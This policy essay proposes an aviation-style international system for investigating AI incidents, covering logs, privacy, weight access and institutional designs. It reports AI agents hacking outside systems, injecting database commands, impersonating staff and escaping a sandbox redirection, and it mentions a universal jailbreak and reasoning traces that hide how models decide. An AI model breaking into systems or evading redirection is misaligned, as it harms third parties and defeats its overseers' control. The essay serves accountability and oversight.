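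This is becoming more useful because the written reasoning in the logs is becoming less informative. Ezell and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing the steps down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and notes that OpenAI has reported a similar decline for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could become less effective.

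According to Lindsey, the team has moved from trying to explain models completely to work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic uses tools based on this translation to monitor its models, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

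In the hospital case, such tools might suggest that the model was treating a weight in pounds as kilograms when it wrote the wrong order. Investigators should treat that as a lead. They could test it by correcting the unit in the input and counting the errors again, which would give much stronger evidence than a translation of the model's internal activity. The tools probably can't yet trace the mistake to a particular part of the training data or rule out other causes.

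Engineers can fix a system without knowing why it failed, as happened after the unexplained data spikes on Qantas flight 72. The firm in B could make the ordering software reject any dose above a safe maximum before anyone understood the model's error.

Interpretability also requires access to the model's weights, and usually rerunning the model, because companies don't normally store all of its internal activity. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident contains no interpretability work. Investigators could not have done any on the main model without being able to run it.

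### Patients' privacy and developers' secrets

The most useful logs in the hospital case are also among the most private, because they contain names, diagnoses and test results. Ezell and colleagues suggest replacing users' identities with codes, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. A patient with a rare disease in a small town may be easy to identify even without a name.

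Many logs don't last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days would be enough for a death on the same day, but not if the agent had been giving slightly low doses and doctors noticed the pattern two months later. The paper recommends keeping logs longer where an error could be severe, and ordering medicines for hospital patients clearly qualifies.

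Some customers ask the developer to keep no data. Hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it could leave investigators without the developer's copy of the evidence. Anthropic now offers companies a service that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Such monitoring may catch a hacker, but nobody was misusing the hospital agent. The better solution is for the hospital to keep the full log itself, under the same rules as its other medical records. Investigators in D could then see the log without sending patients' data abroad, although they would still need the model.

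AI developers have secrets, including the weights, the training data and sometimes the instructions. Clause 5.25 of Annex 13 entitles accredited representatives to copies of all pertinent documents. If a similar rule applied to AI failures, a developer's secrets could reach governments whose own companies compete with it. Aircraft manufacturers face a similar risk, but a rival could not build an airliner just from knowing how a flight control computer works, whereas copying a model's weights would give it most of the product.

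Investigators don't always need a copy of the weights. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting them work at the developer's offices or through a controlled connection, with technical support from the company. D's investigators could run 3,000 tests this way. They would have to trust that they were testing the model that wrote the fatal order, unless a third party held the fingerprint from Tuesday evening and they could check the model against it. Clause 5.14.1 of Annex 13 already recommends that states agree on limits to the use of information before they exchange it. A and D would need to settle those limits before an accident, because the logs may expire while they negotiate.

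## The case for an international AI investigation system, and the objections

When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal used by Services Australia in June 2026, the agent's logs were with the company in the United States, and Australia had no right to send anybody to examine them. An international system modelled on Annex 13 would create such a right. The case for it rests on five premises:

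1. One model's failures recur across borders, so one investigation can serve many states.
2. People will speak candidly to investigators if the law protects what they say.
3. Investigators can stay independent while relying on the developer's experts.
4. The developer's home state will open its files to foreign investigators.
5. Those who receive the findings will act on them.

A national board could do useful work even if the fourth premise were false, but an international system needs all five to be at least partly true.

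### Failures that cross borders

Agents from three rival developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broken into outside systems during tests. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If each developer studies only its own cases, nobody has the job of finding out whether the incidents share a cause.

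A proper investigation would also produce much better evidence than the public catalogues do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation databases but has no investigators. Since the database's editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. The other entries lack the kind of detail that official investigators published about the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Largely because of that detail, one researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk from public documents about the crash.

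One investigation may not serve every state. A fault in the model probably matters wherever people use it. But if the cause of an incident is a badly isolated test network or one hospital's records system, investigators elsewhere may learn little from it.

Police forces also have a strong claim to investigate many AI cases. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the police have to identify and arrest the attacker, which a no-blame investigation cannot do. The US guidance on AI control incidents reflects this distinction by excluding actions that an adversary directed.

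However, the police can do little about an agent that broke in without instructions. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and an agent acting alone leaves no obvious suspect. On the first day, nobody can tell whether the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions. Clause 5.11 of Annex 13 is a workable rule for such cases. It requires investigators who suspect an unlawful attack to make sure the security authorities know at once. The safety investigation can then continue alongside the criminal one, as it did for flight MH17.

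### Candour and lawsuits

Some organisations already report their own failures without any legal protection. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to inject commands into a database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one.

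Both organisations published accounts in November, and Trajectory admitted in its account to a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish, but concedes that two reports are limited evidence. Also, nobody was harmed, so neither organisation had much to fear from a court.

OpenAI's experience is a better guide to how candour can hurt a company. Within weeks of its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, senators from both parties were demanding more information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, Republican Josh Hawley, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FTC's subpoenas followed in October. OpenAI could hardly have kept the breach secret,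 but a company that discovers a failure nobody else has noticed may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

Several authors propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report under set conditions. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the think tank GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends pilot schemes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests shielding firms from liability when they disclose near misses, or giving them credit with regulators for good faith. The idea has a long history in safety engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes the lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety" from the engineer Nancy Leveson and applies it to AI.

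If the protection covered every fact in a report, a company could keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it. Clause 5.12 of Annex 13 offers a narrower model, which protects what people tell investigators but still lets courts obtain the original logs and emails. A rule like this would help an engineer who made an honest mistake more than it would help the company.

One country's legal protections also do not bind another country's courts. Suppose an OpenAI engineer spoke to Australian investigators under an Australian safe harbour. If a copy of the statement reached the United States, a court there could still order its release. Members of an international system would therefore have to honour each other's protections, and some would have to change their evidence laws to do so.

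The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, would keep most near misses out of formal reporting, arguing that voluntary channels are generally better for sharing and analysing them. GovAI wants to make reporting near misses compulsory. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the Forum is right that a regulator could receive more trivial reports than it can handle. Aviation requires notification of serious incidents and uses voluntary schemes for lesser ones.

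### Where the experts work

Most people who understand the newest models in detail work for the companies that build them. An investigation authority might struggle to hire them at government salaries, and experts from a rival developer would have a commercial interest in the result.

A small pool of outside experts exists. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that METR spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around its safeguards, and published the result. An international system could make better use of these experts by letting a dozen small countries share one team.

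An investigation may also need fewer people than the volume of evidence suggests. An outside team could have a model review the transcripts, as Anthropic did in its own search for incidents, but should not have the model under investigation judge its own behaviour.

Aviation investigators also depend on the manufacturer but can still criticise it, as KNKT did in its report on the Lion Air crash. But KNKT controlled that investigation, and the NTSB took part as the authority from Boeing's home country. No American body plays that role for AI, so a foreign investigator would have to deal directly with the developer.

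Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, raises a different objection, about independence from government. Gadinis says that since the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so the president could dismiss the head of any new AI agency at will. Members of an investigation board might then hesitate to embarrass a company the president favours.

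This is a serious problem for a purely national board, and one of the better arguments for an international system. Foreign participants can make interference harder to hide, even though they cannot make a national board independent. Representatives of other states who see the evidence can object when a report leaves something out, as the NTSB and the BEA did over Ethiopia's report on flight 302.

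### Secrets and foreign investigators

The fourth premise is the weakest. A government may regard a leading model's weights as a strategic asset, and a detailed account of how an agent broke into a network could help others do the same. In the United States, a Pentagon official is designing the process for reporting incidents, and the National Security Agency helped write the guidance on handling them.

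Some proposals would strengthen this connection with national security. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes advanced AI as "security-critical", along with aviation, civilian nuclear power and some life sciences research, and would require incident reporting by law. A government would probably receive more reports under such a law, but officials who handle them as security intelligence are less likely to share them with another country's investigators.

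States also have less reason to exchange information about AI systems than about aircraft. The United States gives foreign investigators information about Boeing's aircraft, and it expects the same from France when an Airbus crashes in America. Boeing also needs foreign airlines and regulators to trust its products. The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so most countries have little information of their own to offer in return.

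The best reply is that investigators can learn a lot without taking secrets home, by testing the model remotely or asking the home state's experts to test it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses technology that could make the results easier to trust. A protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, can produce a signed statement of which software it ran. Developers can also sign the requests that an agent sends to its tools. In the hospital example, these signatures could add to the digital fingerprint's evidence that investigators were testing the right model.

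Ansari expects these methods to be more useful to states that have an agreement than to a single regulator, because the states can set up a common authority to verify the signatures. But Ansari finds none of the twenty methods in the study adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. Signed records therefore can't force a reluctant government to reveal what happened, though they can help governments that already want to cooperate.

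A cloud company may hold a second copy of the evidence. According to Ansari, Google's cloud platform keeps the inputs and outputs of certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, for 60 days, regardless of the developer's own data-retention policy. Investigators could ask the cloud company for these records if the company's home state allowed their release.

How far a government will cooperate probably depends on the type of failure. If an AI system prescribed the wrong dose of a blood thinner, the logs would contain little of military value, so the developer's home state might well share them. It would be much less willing to share the logs of an agent that found unknown flaws in a foreign network. Most of the incidents that prompted the 2026 calls for investigators were break-ins, the kind of failure governments are most likely to keep secret.

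### Acting on the findings

An airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design, and must be registered in a country. This lets a regulator ground it if the manufacturer ignores a safety problem. Most countries require no comparable licence for an AI model, and no treaty gives them any authority over a foreign developer. A developer could therefore ignore an investigator's recommendations.

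The European Union does have leverage over developers of general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power resembles a state's right to close its airspace to an aircraft type, as many states did with the 737 MAX.

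The Hugging Face breach is an early test of the Act. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They note that the breach may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report it. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, the definition includes cybersecurity breaches.

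Developers have also made some changes voluntarily. Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal tests, and six companies signed a White House accord in September that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. A software fix can reach every customer within hours, whereas airlines may need years to install new equipment. But companies are least likely to volunteer for expensive changes, such as delaying a model or testing it for several more months. GovAI therefore recommends that the law require developers to plan how they will fix failures, that someone check the work, and that the whole industry learn the lessons.

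The comparison can also make aviation look better than it is. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* reported complaints that national agencies had published too few reports to produce useful recommendations. An AI version of Annex 13 would have the same weakness unless members agreed to penalize missing reports.

### Who has proposed what

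The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis makes the most direct proposal to apply the aviation model to AI. According to Ansari, he argues that two aviation principles would substantially improve the EU AI Act's incident reporting: separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. GovAI's brief has a similar aim but starts from the gaps in current law. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold for compulsory reporting, and EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident. GovAI would require one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing or a company's internal use, and would specify which data developers have to preserve.

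Ansari supports applying part of the aviation model to AI. The study adopts aviation's separation of operators, regulators and investigators, because without it operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. It also draws on the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale and on anti-money-laundering rules. But it finds that no existing system fits AI exactly, and it considers the choice of institution an open question.

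American proposals concentrate on national bodies. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended an independent investigation agency two years before the bills now in Congress. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a temporary bipartisan commission, like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and reviewers inside the companies in the meantime. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. A temporary commission could help Congress write a law, but it could not investigate incidents that happen after it disbands.

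Gadinis is the clearest sceptic and would create no new government agencies. He proposes an independent board to write safety standards and a body of auditors to check that developers follow them. His model is accounting, where the profession set up an international committee in London in 1973. Its board became independent of the industry in 2001, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards, so a body can gain worldwide influence without a treaty. But auditors check whether a company followed the rules, and the US inquiries into MCAS found an unsafe aircraft whose manufacturer had apparently complied with the rules, so somebody still has to investigate failures that a standard's writers did not foresee.

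At the international level, most of the work so far concerns reporting and research. Sidhu and colleagues describe the OECD's 2025 common reporting framework, which is meant as a global benchmark. It could give investigators in different countries comparable records, but it does not provide for the investigators themselves. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to assess existing research, and the network of national AI safety institutes has run joint tests of models. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) is more directly relevant. It describes closed-door talks, building on the OECD's work, about the institutions that countries would need for serious AI incidents. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) reports a broader demand, from more than 100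 experts, for independent oversight of the top AI companies.

### Four possible designs

| Design | Access to evidence | Independence | Feasibility | Is existing law enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National boards linked by agreements | Compulsory at home if national law allows it, by consent abroad | Varies by country, though partners can object in public | High for voluntary cooperation | Yes, but only for voluntary cooperation |
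| Regional body | Strong over companies that sell in the region | Less exposed to any one government, but compromised if it also enforces the law | Good in the EU, lower elsewhere | Partly, in the EU |
| Treaty with an annex like Annex 13 | Strong on paper, weaker if states can declare exceptions | Several states take part in each investigation | Low without both the United States and China | No |
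| Standing international investigator | Only what states agree to give | Strong against pressure from any single state | Very low if it has powers of its own | No, except as an invited guest |

Cooperation between national boards could start soonest. The British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum on cooperation in 2024, and a similar one could cover joint tests after an incident. Ansari points to a precedent in financial regulation, the Egmont Group, through which national financial intelligence units exchange information about suspected money laundering. European crash investigators also pool their results in a yearly database of completed investigations and recommendations, which they share with governments and industry, according to ECAC's *Spotlight ACC*. But without new laws the boards would depend on companies' consent, since Britain's institute has no statutory powers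 and neither American bill has passed.

The EU's AI Office in Brussels already has some of the powers a regional investigation body would need. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts to help. Its main weakness as an investigator is that it also enforces the AI Act, so an engineer who speaks to it candidly may be helping it to prepare a fine. The EU would need new legislation to give the work to a separate authority with protected interviews. A similar conflict has arisen in aviation. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates crashes for several former Soviet states, also certified aircraft for many years, so it could have to investigate a design it had approved.

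A treaty would give states the firmest rights, but it would take the longest. States signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, and ICAO adopted the first edition of Annex 13 more than six years later. Once in place, the same structure would suit AI, because a council could update the technical rules without every parliament ratifying them again. However, if the AI treaty let states opt out of particular rules by declaring differences, as the Chicago Convention does, a state could join and still refuse to share model weights or security flaws. If the treaty allowed no exceptions, the states with the most evidence would probably not join.

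A standing international investigator would be the least dependent on any one government, but its independence would be of little use without access to evidence and witnesses. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to make a Ryanair flight land in Minsk and then arrested a journalist on board. ICAO sent a fact-finding team, which could not determine who was responsible for the threat in its first report, in January 2022. After the air traffic controller left Belarus and spoke to the team, a second report that July attributed the threat to senior Belarusian officials. An investigator of AI incidents without legal powers might also have to wait for an employee to come forward.

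The first two designs could help prepare for a treaty by settling common log formats and confidentiality terms in real cases. Aviation developed in a similar order. Winfield and colleagues date the first national air accident investigation agency to 1915, thirty-six years before the first edition of Annex 13.
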